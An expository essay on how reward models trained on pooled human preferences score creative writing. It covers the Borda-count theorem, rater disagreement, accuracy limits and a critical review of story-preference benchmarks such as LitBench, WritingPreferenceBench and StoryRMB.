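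Writers have reported a similar gap between what they value and how they judge. One of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts, after learning that they had preferred some AI excerpts, said they had been looking "primarily for just readability" and worried that they had chosen easier writing over something more unusual. The discovery was unsettling, so this explanation may not accurately describe their original reasoning. If it does, they were judging by a standard usually associated with lay readers.

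Larger datasets show how much of a shared preference people can put into words. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* compares two models trained on readers' verdicts, one given the text itself and the other given only the text's scores on written criteria. For stories on a Reddit writing forum, the model with up to 144 criteria ranked a popular story above an unpopular one 66.5% of the time, compared with 79.2% for the model given the text. Guessing would give 50%, so the criteria captured about 57% of the text model's gain over guessing.

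For expert-curated lists of the best stories, the criteria captured everything the other model could predict. Editors' shared preferences may therefore be easier to write into a rubric than a crowd's. This doesn't show that editors' private preferences are easier to explain, because the comparison only covers what a model can predict from their collective choices.

In the same paper, making the models depend more heavily on written criteria caused them to lose some of the preference that the criteria didn't cover. Two people who examined texts that the criteria undervalued often pointed to clear writing, a twist or novelty. These qualities are hard to define well enough for someone else to score. Human raters who follow a rubric closely might neglect them too, although the experiment tested only models.

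### Learning a standard or learning to like it

The MFA writers agreed much more than lay readers about the same excerpts, which supporters of a common standard can cite as evidence. But training may teach people a convention without changing what they like. A student can learn that a workshop values ambiguous endings, mark stories accordingly, and still prefer novels that resolve everything. People can apply a standard other than their own taste, as some of the women in the experiment by Leder and colleagues did when they estimated what others would like.

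If training helps readers notice qualities that they then enjoy, labels from trained raters are better evidence of what readers want. But training may only teach raters to apply the developer's criteria, which would make their labels more consistent. A reward model would then learn those criteria, and its high agreement with the raters would be little evidence of what readers enjoy.

An experiment could separate these explanations by teaching two different standards. Researchers would randomly assign lay readers to three groups. The first would learn a rubric that favours restraint and ambiguity, and the second a rubric that favours clarity and a resolved ending. The third would spend the same time reading and discussing stories without a rubric, to measure the effect of practice alone.

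Before the training and again several weeks after it, everyone would read the openings of new pairs of stories and say which was better and which they would rather go on reading. They could then take one story home, without being paid to finish it, so that their choice reflected more than a wish to please the researchers. Repeating some pairs a week later would show how much of any improvement came from reduced noise. The three explanations predict different results for the groups that learned a rubric.

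| What training does | Agreement within each group on which story is better | Agreement between the two groups on which is better | Which story people take home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals a common standard | Rises | Rises | Both groups move towards the same stories |
| Teaches a convention | Rises | Stays the same or falls | Little change |
| Creates a new taste | Rises | Stays the same or falls | Each group moves towards its own rubric |

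Most calibration exercises measure only agreement within a group. That can't distinguish between these outcomes, because agreement would rise in all three. The test would also need many pairs. The standard error of the rate at which two particular raters agree is about 11 percentage points with 20 pairs and about 3.5 with 200.

A cheaper test could reuse the excerpts that MFA writers and lay readers have already judged. Researchers would ask new members of both groups which excerpt is better written and, separately, which one they would rather keep reading. If the writers agreed strongly on the first question but no more than lay readers on the second, their agreement would look like a professional convention. If they agreed strongly on both, they would also share a taste, though the test couldn't show whether their training had created that taste or people who already had it had chosen to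 become writers.

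## What does one score fitted to pooled labels represent?

Readers have lasting differences in taste, and even expert raters disagree, but a reward model gives each story a single score. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to pooled labels ranks texts by their Borda count, which is how often each text beats the others on average. Under those conditions, the score doesn't follow the majority or reflect how much readers enjoy each story on average. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the rule in the 18th century as a way to run elections.

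### The theorem and why it holds

Take a set of stories written for the same request, and let p(a, b) be the share of readers who prefer story a to story b. The Borda count of a is the average of p(a, b) over its rivals. The theorem states that

r(a) > r(b) exactly when Borda(a) > Borda(b)

This result requires three conditions. There must be enough labels to estimate every p(a, b) accurately, raters must compare every pair equally often, and the reward model must be able to give each story any score, regardless of the scores it gives the others. Halpern and colleagues relax the second condition by letting some stories appear more often than others, as long as the two stories in each pair are drawn independently from the same pool. The average then gives more weight to comparisons with stories that appear more often.

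The proof starts from the point where training has made the loss as small as possible, so that no small change to any score would reduce it further. With the two bear stories described earlier, this happened when the predicted share of wins for A matched the actual 65%. When a story has several rivals, the labels from all its comparisons push its score up and down, and these pushes balance when

sum over rivals of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over rivals of p(a, b)

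The left side is the number of wins the model predicts for story a if it is compared once with each other story, and the right side is the actual number. The fitted model therefore matches every story's total wins, but its predictions for individual pairs can be wrong.

Counting each story's comparison with itself as half a win adds ½ to both sides. The left side becomes the sum of σ(t − r(b)) over all stories b, with t = r(a). This sum is the same function of t for every story a, and it always increases with t. So one story has a higher score than another exactly when it has more actual wins.

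Halpern and colleagues trace the balance equation to a 1929 paper by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo on tournament results. Siththaranjan and colleagues applied the result to raters whose differences are not part of the reward model's input. The proof uses only the shares p(a, b), so it holds whether disagreement comes from taste, noise or both.

### Three stories

Suppose 55% of readers rank three stories A, B, C from best to worst, and the other 45% rank them B, C, A. A is preferred to each of the other two stories by 55% of readers, so its average win rate is 0.55. Every reader prefers B to C, and 45% prefer B to A, so B's average win rate is (0.45 + 1) / 2 = 0.725. C's is (0.45 + 0) / 2 = 0.225. Solving the balance equations with C's reward set at 0 gives rewards of about 0.99 for A and 1.52 for B.

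| Pair | Readers who prefer the first story | Prediction from the fitted rewards |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 55% | 37% |
| A and C | 55% | 73% |
| B and C | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions in the table are wrong, although A's two predicted win rates add up to 110%, as its actual ones do. The model predicts that B beats A 63% of the time, when the true figure is 45%. The fitted order is B, A, C, which isn't the order of any reader in the example. B comes first because no reader puts it last, whereas 45% put A last.

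*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with the same structure, in which five people rank colours. Three rank them blue, red, green, and two rank them red, green, blue. Blue is the majority's favourite, but red has seven pairwise wins to blue's six.

Developers can change which story ranks first by taking a majority vote on each pair before training, even if they mean only to clean the data. In the three-story example, the labels would then record that A beats both B and C, and that B beats C, so A would come first. Halpern and colleagues identify this as the Copeland rule, which ranks texts by how many others they beat by majority vote.

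### Why a better reward model doesn't solve the problem

The table's errors come from giving each story a single score, so more data or a larger model wouldn't remove them. With single scores, A's lead over C must equal A's lead over B plus B's lead over C. Fitting the first two pairs would require A to lead both B and C by 0.20. B and C would then have equal scores, but every reader prefers B to C.

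Sometimes the majority preferences form a circle. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, use an example in which the first text beats the second, the second beats the third and the third beats the first, each with two thirds of the labels. This can happen even if every reader is consistent, when a third of them rank the texts 1, 2, 3, a third 2, 3, 1 and a third 3, 1, 2. The best fit gives all three texts the same score, so it predicts an even split for every pair.

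Dong and colleagues show that a reward model that distinguishes texts more finely can make this problem worse. A crude model might treat a bleak story and a funny one as equivalent, which loses information but also hides any conflict about them. A finer model separates them, so it has to fit a single score to more comparisons that may conflict. In experiments that included the Jester joke ratings, as models represented texts in more detail, the error from lost information fell and the error from irreconcilable preferences rose. Total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

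Dong and colleagues cite a seemingly contrary result from 2025 work by Xiao and colleagues, which shows that training does respect majorities if a single rater labels each pair, as is common in practice. This guarantee is probably weaker than it sounds, because the majority label for each pair is then just one rater's choice, and most readers might have chosen the other text. Reward models also learn from similar pairs, so a thousand pairs of a bleak story and a cheerful one, with one label each, can act much like one pair with a thousand labels.

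Real reward models don't meet the theorem's third condition either, because the same parameters determine the scores of all texts. As Halpern and colleagues explain, *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a model whose score is a weighted sum of a text's features can score one text below another even if every rater prefers the first. The model has one set of weights for all comparisons, and the best overall fit can get a unanimous pair wrong in order to fit other pairs that affect the loss more. A true Borda ranking would never place the unanimously preferred text lower. The proof relies on constructed cases, so it doesn't show how often the problem occurs with stories.

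Training therefore aims at the Borda count, but a particular reward model may miss it. In a small artificial test by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the learned scores followed it closely. They also fine-tuned a language model with 7 billion parameters on labels that mixed two instructions, one to prefer the more helpful answer and the other to prefer the less harmful one. On 187 pairs of a safe and a harmful answer, a reward model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52% of pairs, one trained only on harmlessness labels in 4%, and one trained on both in 25%. Pooling the labels thus produced a compromise in a real language model, although ways of averaging other than the Borda count could give similar figures.

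### Strength of feeling

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count is an average of percentiles. It uses only the story's position in each reader's own ranking. With three stories, a first choice is worth 1, a second choice ½ and a last choice 0, so B's count is 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × ½ = 0.725. A reader's first choice earns 1 whether they love the story or only slightly prefer it to the other two.

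Another of their examples shows how much this can matter. The table gives each option's value to raters, and one can think of the options as stories.

| Option | Value to raters | Average value | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 for 60% of raters, 0 for the rest | 6 | 0.60 |
| Second | 3 for 90% of raters, 1 for the rest | 2.8 | 0.65 |
| Third | 2 for everyone | 2 | 0.25 |

The first option has by far the highest average value, and 60% of raters prefer it to each of the others. The second still gets the highest reward because raters so reliably prefer it to the third.

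The artificial test used options numbered from 0 to 1. All raters valued each option below 0.8 at its number. Above 0.8, half the raters valued an option at twice its number and half at zero, so its average value still equaled its number. The Borda count drops sharply at 0.8, from about 0.9 for the best undisputed options to between 0.45 and 0.55 for the disputed ones. A score that followed the Borda count would therefore rank the options with the highest average value in the middle.

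Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the Borda order matches the order by average enjoyment if readers' departures from the average follow the same distribution for every story and are unrelated from one story to the next. This is roughly what supporters of the noise view have in mind. Private taste is unlikely to meet either condition, because some stories divide readers more than others, and a reader who dislikes one sentimental ending will probably dislike the next.

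Processing the labels differently can't fully solve this. Suppose half the readers prefer story A and half prefer story B. In one population, those who prefer B like it 3 points more than A, and those who prefer A like it 1 point more than B. In another population, these margins are reversed. On average, readers like B more in the first population and A more in the second, but the labels split evenly in both.

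This argument assumes that readers always choose the story they enjoy more. If they choose less consistently when they are nearly indifferent, as in the Bradley–Terry model, the labels carry some information about how strong their preferences are. But the choice rate can't go above 100%, so a strong preference and an overwhelming one produce nearly the same rate.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much enjoyment readers can lose this way. They assume that each reader chooses between texts with probabilities given by their own Bradley–Terry model, and compare the best achievable average enjoyment with the average from the text that a method selects. Suppose a reader would choose their least favourite text over their favourite 1% of the time. If each reader provides one comparison, no method can guarantee more than about 43% of the best average.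 For the Borda winner, they show that the guaranteed share is between about 18% and 43%. These are worst cases from constructed populations, so typical losses could be much smaller.

### Division and indifference

An even split of labels can mean that readers don't care which of two stories wins, or that half of them love the first and hate the second while the rest feel the opposite. In both cases p = 0.5, and if no other stories are compared, the two stories get equal scores. A developer therefore can't tell from the scores which pairs readers strongly disagree about.

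Adding a third story doesn't necessarily help. Ouaguenouni, Garrido-Lucero and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, compare two populations. In the first, all six possible rankings of three options are equally common. In the second, half rank them A, B, C and the other half C, B, A. Every pair splits 50–50 in both populations, so a reward model fitted to either would give all three options the same score.

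The two populations choose differently when people pick a favourite from all three options. Each option is the favourite of a third of the first population, while the second splits evenly between A and C, and nobody picks B. Ouaguenouni and colleagues prove that two common measures of division, including how much an option's rank varies between people, require choices among three options and can't be calculated from pooled pairs. The rankings that Ouyang and colleagues collected contain this information, but their loss used only the pairs within each ranking.

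Pairs are enough if the developer already knows how tastes vary. For example, the developer might know that each reader has an ideal level of darkness and likes a story less the further it is from that level. Readers of real fiction differ in many ways at once, and nobody has shown that a simple pattern like this describes them.

The same confusion can arise within one reader. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) distinguishes between a person who sees no important difference between two options and one whose values conflict strongly over which is better. A reader who admires one story's prose and another's plot might find no satisfactory way to choose. A forced choice still produces a winner, and the Bradley–Terry model treats any later change of mind as noise. In the paper's simulations, letting people report that they couldn't decide considerably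 reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. The paper's examples are moral decisions, so the benefit for fiction is untested.

### Who rated, and what they compared

The winner in the three-story example depends on the mix of raters. If a share q of raters rank the stories A, B, C and the rest rank them B, C, A, then A's average win rate is q and B's is 1 − q/2. A overtakes B only when q exceeds two thirds. When q is between one half and two thirds, most raters rank A first, but B has the higher average win rate.

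Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, prove more generally that once one group supplies a large enough share of the labels, the learned ranking becomes identical to that group's own. Their formula gives the same two-thirds threshold for this example. With ten texts the threshold can be as high as 90%, because the group's preference has to prevail in every disagreement, including those about texts it ranks next to each other. A smaller group can still decide many individual pairs. Lin and Brown also show that, under ideal conditions, pooling preserves any preference that everyone shares, as it does for B and C.

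The mix of raters could matter a great deal for literary writing. In the comparison by Chakrabarty and colleagues, experts chose the prompted AI excerpt as better written 27% of the time, and lay readers chose it 57% of the time. If a developer pooled labels from both groups, the human excerpts would win overall only if experts supplied more than about 23% of the labels. The developer's budget could easily determine that share, since experts cost much more.

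Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda elections also reward tactical voting. If the 55% who like A best claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall to 0.45 and A would come first with 0.55. Paid raters have little reason to do this, but users who know their feedback shapes a model might try it.

The choice of texts can matter as much as the choice of raters. If developers remove C from the three-story example, only the comparison between A and B remains. A then leads by about 0.20 points, although no reader has changed their mind about either story. Including C had raised B's score relative to A's because everyone prefers B to C, while nearly half of readers prefer C to A.

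If developers draw both stories in each pair independently from a pool, B outranks A whenever C makes up more than 10% of the pool. A would rank first in a pool with one copy of C and ten stories that are near-copies of A or B, in any mixture, because C would make up only about 9%. Language models often produce many versions of the same story, so the number of near-copies may reflect how the model writes more than what readers like. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to texts with many close neighbours, but developers then have to decide when two stories count as close.

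If most pairs include the same text C, the scores of A and B depend mainly on how each does against C, and direct comparisons between A and B matter less. Gölz and colleagues show that the fit is then less accurate on rarely compared pairs. Developers often use the model they are training to generate the stories being compared, so a high score may mostly mean that a story beats that model's usual work.

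The problem gets worse when the two texts in a pair aren't drawn independently from the same pool, for example because developers match strong stories with each other. Gölz and colleagues prove that the loss of average enjoyment can then be unlimited, and they see no obvious way to extend the Borda result to this case. They raise the same concern about Chatbot Arena, which publicly ranks language models by users' votes and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

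Dai and Fleisig (2024) point out in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* that raters in reward training may not represent the public, that each sees only some of the texts, and that nothing guarantees which raters judge which texts. If horror fans label most of the horror stories and romance fans most of the romances, the scores in each genre will reflect different people's tastes. Elections avoid some of these problems because every voter can rank every candidate.

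### When a compromise is the right target

A developer who has to offer one story to an unknown reader has a good reason to choose B in the three-story example. B is always the reader's first or second choice, whereas A has a 45% chance of being their least favourite. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favouring consensus candidates and smoothing over sharp disagreement, which may be what a general-purpose writing assistant needs.

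B also gives more enjoyment on average if readers like their second choice enough. Suppose every reader values their favourite story at 1, their second choice at m and their least favourite at 0. A's average is 0.55 and B's is 0.45 + 0.55m, so B is better whenever m is above about 0.18. The Borda count sets m to 0.5, so it picks B, which is the right choice here unless readers like their second choice only slightly more than their last.

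Readers choose fiction from a large supply, and they may value one story they love far more than several they would merely finish. If so, a reader's second choice is worth little to them, and a developer should accept some risk of annoying some readers to delight others. Neither the labels nor the fitted score can show whether readers feel this way.

The argument also weakens as the developer learns about the reader. In the Jester experiment, once someone had rated enough jokes, the ratings of similar people became a better guide than the group average. If a reader has said they like ambiguous endings, the developer has little reason to give them the story that offends the fewest people. A reader who asks for five stories is also badly served by five versions of the same compromise, and scoring each text separately does nothing to prevent this.

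A method that works well for the population on average can still work badly for some readers. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) examines an alternative to reward models that learns a mixture of responses directly from the comparisons. This method has the best possible guarantee for average enjoyment across the population, but the guarantee doesn't extend to groups within it. If most raters dislike experimental prose, for example, readers who love it could do badly under this method or a reward model. Siththaranjan and colleagues note the opposite danger, that fully weighting preferences by their strength could let a small group with extreme preferences dominate.

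Halpern and colleagues report that the Borda count is often criticised because it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. The theorem supports this only in part. A story that half of readers rank first and half rank last has the same Borda count as one that everyone ranks in the middle, so the rule doesn't penalise a story just for dividing readers. But the bland story does better under the Borda count than under a rule that counts only first choices, or under average enjoyment when admirers love the distinctive story more than its critics dislike it. If most readers rank the distinctive story highly, it will still get the higher score.

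## What do trained reward models prefer in creative writing?

Under ideal conditions, a reward model fitted to pooled labels ranks texts by their average win rate against the others. Real reward models learn from limited data, so researchers test them on pairs the models haven't seen. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the text that people preferred. An accuracy of 70% could be excellent or poor, depending on how much the raters agree.

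### How disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose a share m of readers prefers the more popular story in a pair. A program that knows this, but knows nothing about the rater whose choice it has to predict, does best by always naming the popular story. It is then right with probability m. Two random raters agree with probability m² + (1 − m)². If d is the amount by which m exceeds one half, these become

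chance of predicting a new rater's choice = ½ + d

chance that two raters agree = ½ + 2d²

Averaging over all pairs gives the best possible accuracy and the agreement rate, a. The agreement rate fixes the average of d², but accuracy depends on the average of d, which can still vary. Accuracy is highest when every pair splits readers in the same proportion, so that d is √((a − ½)/2) for all of them. It is lowest when readers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest. Because d can't exceed ½, 2d² can't exceed d, and the best accuracy can't fall below a. Therefore

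a ≤ best possible accuracy ≤ ½ + √((a − ½)/2)

When two readers agree on 65% of pairs, the highest accuracy a program can reach in predicting one reader's choices depends on how the disagreement is distributed. The maximum is 77% if every pair splits readers 77 to 23, but only 65% if readers are unanimous on 30% of pairs and evenly split on the rest.

| Two raters agree | Best possible accuracy |
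|---|---|
| 55% | 55% to 66% |
| 60% | 60% to 72% |
| 65% | 65% to 77% |
| 73% | 73% to 84% |
| 80% | 80% to 89% |

The lower figure is also the accuracy of a randomly chosen fellow rater. The reward models of Ouyang and colleagues were about as accurate as another rater, since the models' accuracy and the raters' agreement were both between 72% and 73%. The best possible accuracy may have been up to 11 points higher.

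A model can beat this limit if it can learn a rater's own taste from their earlier choices. The limit is also higher when the test's correct answer is the majority choice of several raters. If every pair splits readers 77 to 23, a model that always picks the more popular story would match the majority of three raters on 87% of pairs. With hundreds of raters, the limit approaches 100%, even if any two of them often disagree. A high score on such a test shows that a model has learned readers' shared taste, but it may still predict an individual reader's choices badly.

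### Stories ranked by Reddit votes

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) built a large test from a Reddit forum where people write stories in response to a prompt and readers upvote the ones they like. They paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more upvotes as better. They dropped stories with fewer than 10 upvotes and pairs whose totals differed by less than 25%. Because older posts had more time to collect votes, they kept only pairs where the newer story won. This left 43,827 pairs from before 2023 for training and 2,480 later pairs for testing.

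The best Bradley–Terry reward model, built from a language model with 8 billion parameters, agreed with the votes on 78% of test pairs. The best language model without this training, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed on 73%. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 agreed on 70%, and two small open models agreed on less than 60%. All these models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

The 78% is above the limit implied by most of the agreement rates that researchers have found for stories, which is possible because each answer reflects many votes. But votes are an imperfect measure of preference. A voter may have read only one of the two stories, and readers who gave up on a story may not have voted at all. A story that gets a few early votes may also become easier to find and so get more. Fein and colleagues cite research suggesting that people upvote partly for social reasons, such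 as altruism, and note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated.

The votes seem to reflect differences in the writing. The researchers read 50 of the pairs and found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist or a clever joke, while losing stories were often dry or confusing. Grammatical errors and incoherence didn't usually separate the two, so a reward model would be unlikely to reach 78% just by detecting them.

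A second experiment compared the reward model's scores with the preferences of individual readers. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt were paired. Between 10 and 13 crowd workers then compared each pair. They chose the higher-scoring story 57% of the time and the lower-scoring one 41% of the time. If the scores matched readers' preferences, these pairs should have been easy to judge, since the two stories had the most different scores of the 64.

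The fall from 78% to 57% has at least two possible causes. The reward model learned from stories by people and may judge machine-written stories less well, and the workers' individual choices are harder to predict than vote totals. The paper doesn't report how often the workers agreed, so it's unclear how good 57% is. If two workers agreed on 55% of these pairs, the best possible accuracy would be between 55% and 66%, and 57% would be respectable, but if they agreed on 70%, it would be poor. With only 40 pairs, the 57% could also be off by several points. The best untrained judge did no better than chance on the same stories.

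### Texts without obvious mistakes

*Beyond Correctness* tests whether reward models can tell which of two texts is better when neither has obvious mistakes. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. Twenty language models wrote the texts, and an automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious grammatical errors, factual inconsistencies or not following the request. Trained raters scored the rest on the scale from 0 to 3 described earlier. The team kept a pair if at least two of three raters agreed on which text was better and the scores differed by at least one point. The genres include fiction, poetry, scripts, meeting minutes, CVs and product manuals.

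The agreement rule can exclude a pair only when at least one rater gave both texts the same mark. Otherwise, each of the three raters prefers one of the texts, and at least two must prefer the same one. The required gap in scores does more to remove close pairs. In English, the chosen texts averaged 2.9 and the rejected ones 1.6.

Four conventional reward models, which output only a score, averaged 52.7% accuracy across the two languages. They had apparently learned little of what these raters valued, since disagreement between raters probably can't explain a result this close to guessing. Even if only 73% of readers preferred the same text in each pair, a program that always picked the text most readers prefer would match the majority of three raters 82% of the time.

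The four models averaged 52.7%, but their scores varied widely. RM-Mistral-7B scored 62.6% in English. With 1,200 pairs, the standard error is about 1.4 points, so this model was clearly better than guessing. AceMath-7B comes from a project on mathematical reasoning, so there is little reason to expect it to judge fiction well.

The published table also appears to contain an error. The English results for AceMath-7B and Skywork-Gemma-2-27B match to the decimal in seven of eight genres, and so do their averages and standard deviations. Two unrelated models are very unlikely to match this closely by chance, so one row is probably a copy of the other. If so, the real English results for one of the two models are missing. Leaving out either row raises the overall average only to about 53.5%.

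The paper contrasts the 52.7% with 81.8% for reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, but 81.8% is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The other two reasoning models scored between 50% and 63%, and the average for all three across both languages is 64.6%. One of those two has the same number of parameters as RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B but scored 25 points lower in English, so something other than reasoning must explain much of the best model's success.

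General-purpose language models told to pick the better text averaged 53.9%. Those with extra training in reasoning had no clear advantage. OpenAI's o3 scored 48.1% in English, while Doubao-1.5-Pro, a ByteDance model without this training, scored 68.7%.

*Beyond Correctness* also reports that models' accuracy varies widely between genres and concludes that they rely on brittle rules for each genre. The strongest examples of this variation come from very few pairs. Nearly all the percentages for Chinese poetry are multiples of one eleventh, which suggests there were only 11 pairs. AceMath-7B's score of 18.2% would then mean it got two pairs right, and a third would have raised its score by nine points.

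*Rewarding Creativity* gives some evidence that reasoning helps. Its test set is the 500 story pairs, described earlier, that screenwriters judged. Conventional Bradley–Terry models trained on story preferences scored between 51.8% and 54.1%, and increasing their size from 7 to 32 billion parameters helped little. Models of the same sizes that analysed both stories before choosing scored between 64.5% and 68.3%. The best untrained judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 62%.

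Fein and colleagues found the opposite on Reddit stories. A reward model that only named the winner was 78% accurate, the same as the Bradley–Terry model, but training it to explain its reasoning before choosing lowered its accuracy to 72%. GPT-4.1 wrote the training explanations and was only 70% accurate itself, so the reward model may have learned its mistakes.

### Picking the best of four stories

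In StoryRMB, the test from *StoryAlign*, a reward model picks the best of four stories, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. In 624 of the test's 1,133 sets of stories, four language models each wrote one story, and four other language models ranked them. For 230 of these sets, the rankings differed too much, so people ranked the stories instead. For the other 394, people only checked the models' combined ranking, and kept it if they couldn't decide.

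Each of the remaining 509 sets has one human-written story from the same Reddit forum and three machine-written ones. The researchers presumed that the human story was best and asked English students to confirm it. They started with 600 sets and dropped 91 because the raters were unsure. That accounts for all 600 sets, so no rater decided that a machine-written story was better. This is surprising because lay readers leaned towards the AI excerpts in the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues. The raters may have been reluctant to overturn an answer they were only asked to check.

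The best existing model, GPT-4o, chose the designated story in 66.3% of sets. This is equivalent to about 78% on pairs, measured as a share of the possible improvement over guessing. The best conventional reward model, ArmoRM, reached 49.7%, and several others fell below the 25% expected from guessing. QRM-Llama3.1-8B scored 14.9%, which is too low to come from guessing, so it must have systematically preferred stories that the test counts as worse.

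Reward models did much worse on sets containing a human-written story, and *StoryAlign* concludes that they tend to prefer machine-written ones. In a separate check, an automatic scoring method picked the story labeled best in 94% of the all-machine sets but only 54% of the mixed ones. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers chose the correct answers. Language models produced most of the rankings for the all-machine sets, so it's unsurprising that an automatic method agrees with them. The result for the mixed sets depends on whether readers prefer the human story nearly every time. If they sometimes prefer a machine-written one, some of the reward models' apparent mistakes match readers' taste.

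The team also trained its own reward models, called StoryReward, on the roughly 100,000 pairs mentioned earlier. The better model chose the designated story in 75% of sets. About 30,000 of its training pairs matched a human-written story with a version deliberately made worse using a language model, so it may have learned to favour human writing regardless of quality.

Another experiment avoids that problem by using stories from a single language model, which wrote 16 for each of about 100 premises. Two people ranked the stories independently, and a third settled their disagreements. StoryReward and other reward models then each picked one story from every set of 16. People had ranked StoryReward's pick below the competing model's in fewer than 30% of cases, and some of the rest were ties, so StoryReward had evidently learned something about quality as well as authorship.

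The table summarizes the four tests. The third and fourth columns both cover conventional reward models, but the fourth includes only those that each test's own team trained on story preferences.

| Test | Guessing | Existing conventional models | Conventional models trained on stories | Models that reason first | Best untrained judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench | 50% | – | 78% | 72% | 73% |
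| WritingPreferenceBench, English | 50% | 47% to 63% | – | 57% to 82% | 69% |
| Screenwriters' choices | 50% | – | 52% to 54% | 65% to 68% | 62% |
| StoryRMB | 25% | 15% to 50% | 61% to 75% | – | 66% |

Conventional reward models can learn story preferences, but seldom learn them from general training. They did well on LitBench and StoryRMB, where they trained on tens of thousands of story pairs collected in much the same way as the test pairs. They did poorly on the screenwriters' pairs, where people had labelled only about 4,000 of the training pairs and the rest were pairs to which several language models gave the same label. The poor result may be due to too few human labels, although screenwriters' choices may also be harder to predict than votes.

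### Do reward models fail where raters disagree?

None of these tests has enough raters per text to show how a reward model handles disagreement. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 ratings for each of 750 responses to 50 open-ended requests, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs of responses. The requests come from Infinity-Chat, a collection of real chatbot requests, 58% of which ask for creative content such as jokes or stories.

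Scores from six reward models correlated at 0.33 on average with the responses' mean ratings, ranging from 0.08 to 0.46. Disagreement between raters doesn't explain why these correlations are so low. Even if single-rater reliability were only 0.1, the average of 25 raters' ratings would have a reliability of about 0.74, and a model that had learned the raters' shared taste perfectly could reach a correlation of about 0.86.

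These correlations are a slightly unfair test of the models, because training fixes a text's score only relative to other answers to the same request, so a joke and a slogan with the same score may not be equally good. Correlations for preferences between pairs avoid this problem because both responses answer the same request, but they were even lower, averaging 0.20.

Jiang and colleagues then found that correlations fell among responses of similar quality and among those on which raters disagreed most. They conclude that reward models are poorly calibrated in these cases.

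A correlation tends to fall when the range of values narrows. Suppose a reward model's score is a story's true average rating plus a random error of about half a point. If the stories range from dreadful to brilliant, the differences between them are large compared with the error, and the correlation is high. If all the stories average about 3 out of 5, most of the differences are small compared with the error, so the correlation is lower even though the model's scores are just as accurate.

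When the relationship is a straight line with errors of constant size, the new correlation is

r′ = u·r / √(1 − r² + u²·r²)

where r is the original correlation and u is the share of the ratings' standard deviation that remains. The strictest filter for similar quality removed 152 of the 750 responses, those with the most extreme ratings. Cutting the outer fifth from a bell curve leaves about 66% of its standard deviation, which would lower a correlation of 0.33 to 0.22. The average that Jiang and colleagues found was 0.21. The narrower range could therefore account for almost the whole fall.

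Jiang and colleagues don't adjust for this. They repeat the analysis with other ways of selecting similar responses and describe the results as consistent, but the results differ as they would if a narrower range were lowering the correlation. When they selected similar responses within each request, which left the differences between requests in place, the correlation stayed between 0.28 and 0.33. When they selected from all the responses at once, which narrowed the overall range, it fell to between 0.10 and 0.25.

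Selecting the most disputed responses also narrows the range of average ratings. A response can average 4.8 out of 5 only if nearly everyone gives it full marks, so disputed responses have averages closer to the middle. The correlation also depends on the measure of disagreement. For the 30 most disputed responses by entropy, which is high when ratings are spread evenly over the scale, the correlation was −0.07. For the 30 with the most raters outside the largest group, it was 0.38, slightly higher than for all responses. With only 30 responses, chance can easily move a correlation by 0.2.

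These data therefore don't establish that disagreement itself makes reward models less accurate. Whatever their cause, the low correlations matter to a developer who uses a reward model to choose between several competent stories. Such stories span a narrow range of quality, within which the scores carry little information about which story readers would like best.

### Length, polish and other surface cues

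A reward model that has learned little about stories may still score them systematically, using features such as length. Training strengthens any feature that predicts the labels slightly better than guessing. A weak preference that most raters share, such as one for longer texts, adds up over thousands of pairs. Where tastes conflict, as they might over ambiguous endings, the labels roughly cancel. Length is also easy to detect in every pair, while what makes an ending work differs from one story to the next.

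The Reddit stories show how this happens with length. Before Fein and colleagues balanced their data, the more popular story was longer in 65% of pairs, so a program could have been right that often by always picking the longer one. They removed pairs until the more popular story was shorter as often as it was longer. When they trained a small reward model without this step, it strongly preferred the longer story in most pairs and reached only 70% accuracy on the balanced test, despite having about a million training pairs.

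WritingPreferenceBench may still have some of this bias. *Beyond Correctness* describes its pairs as matched for length, but the chosen English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840. A few very long texts account for much of the gap, since the medians are 962 and 792. Always choosing the longer text would probably do better than chance, and might do better than some of the reward models, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

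The preference for length comes partly from people. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), people rated AI responses in general conversations, not just creative ones. Of the measured features, length had the strongest association with the ratings, although the study's survey of people's priorities didn't cover it. But all the measured features together added little. Which model wrote each response and where it appeared explained 19.5% of the variation in ratings within a conversation, and adding the features raised this to 25.6%.

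Language models acting as judges can also prefer longer stories. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) tested small models from two families before and after the training that turns them into assistants. After training, both favoured longer stories when asked which was more creative, and one also did so when asked which was better. Both also favoured whichever story appeared in a particular position, and what they counted as "more creative" became unstable. The training barely shifted their preferences towards predictable writing, which had been the researchers' main concern.

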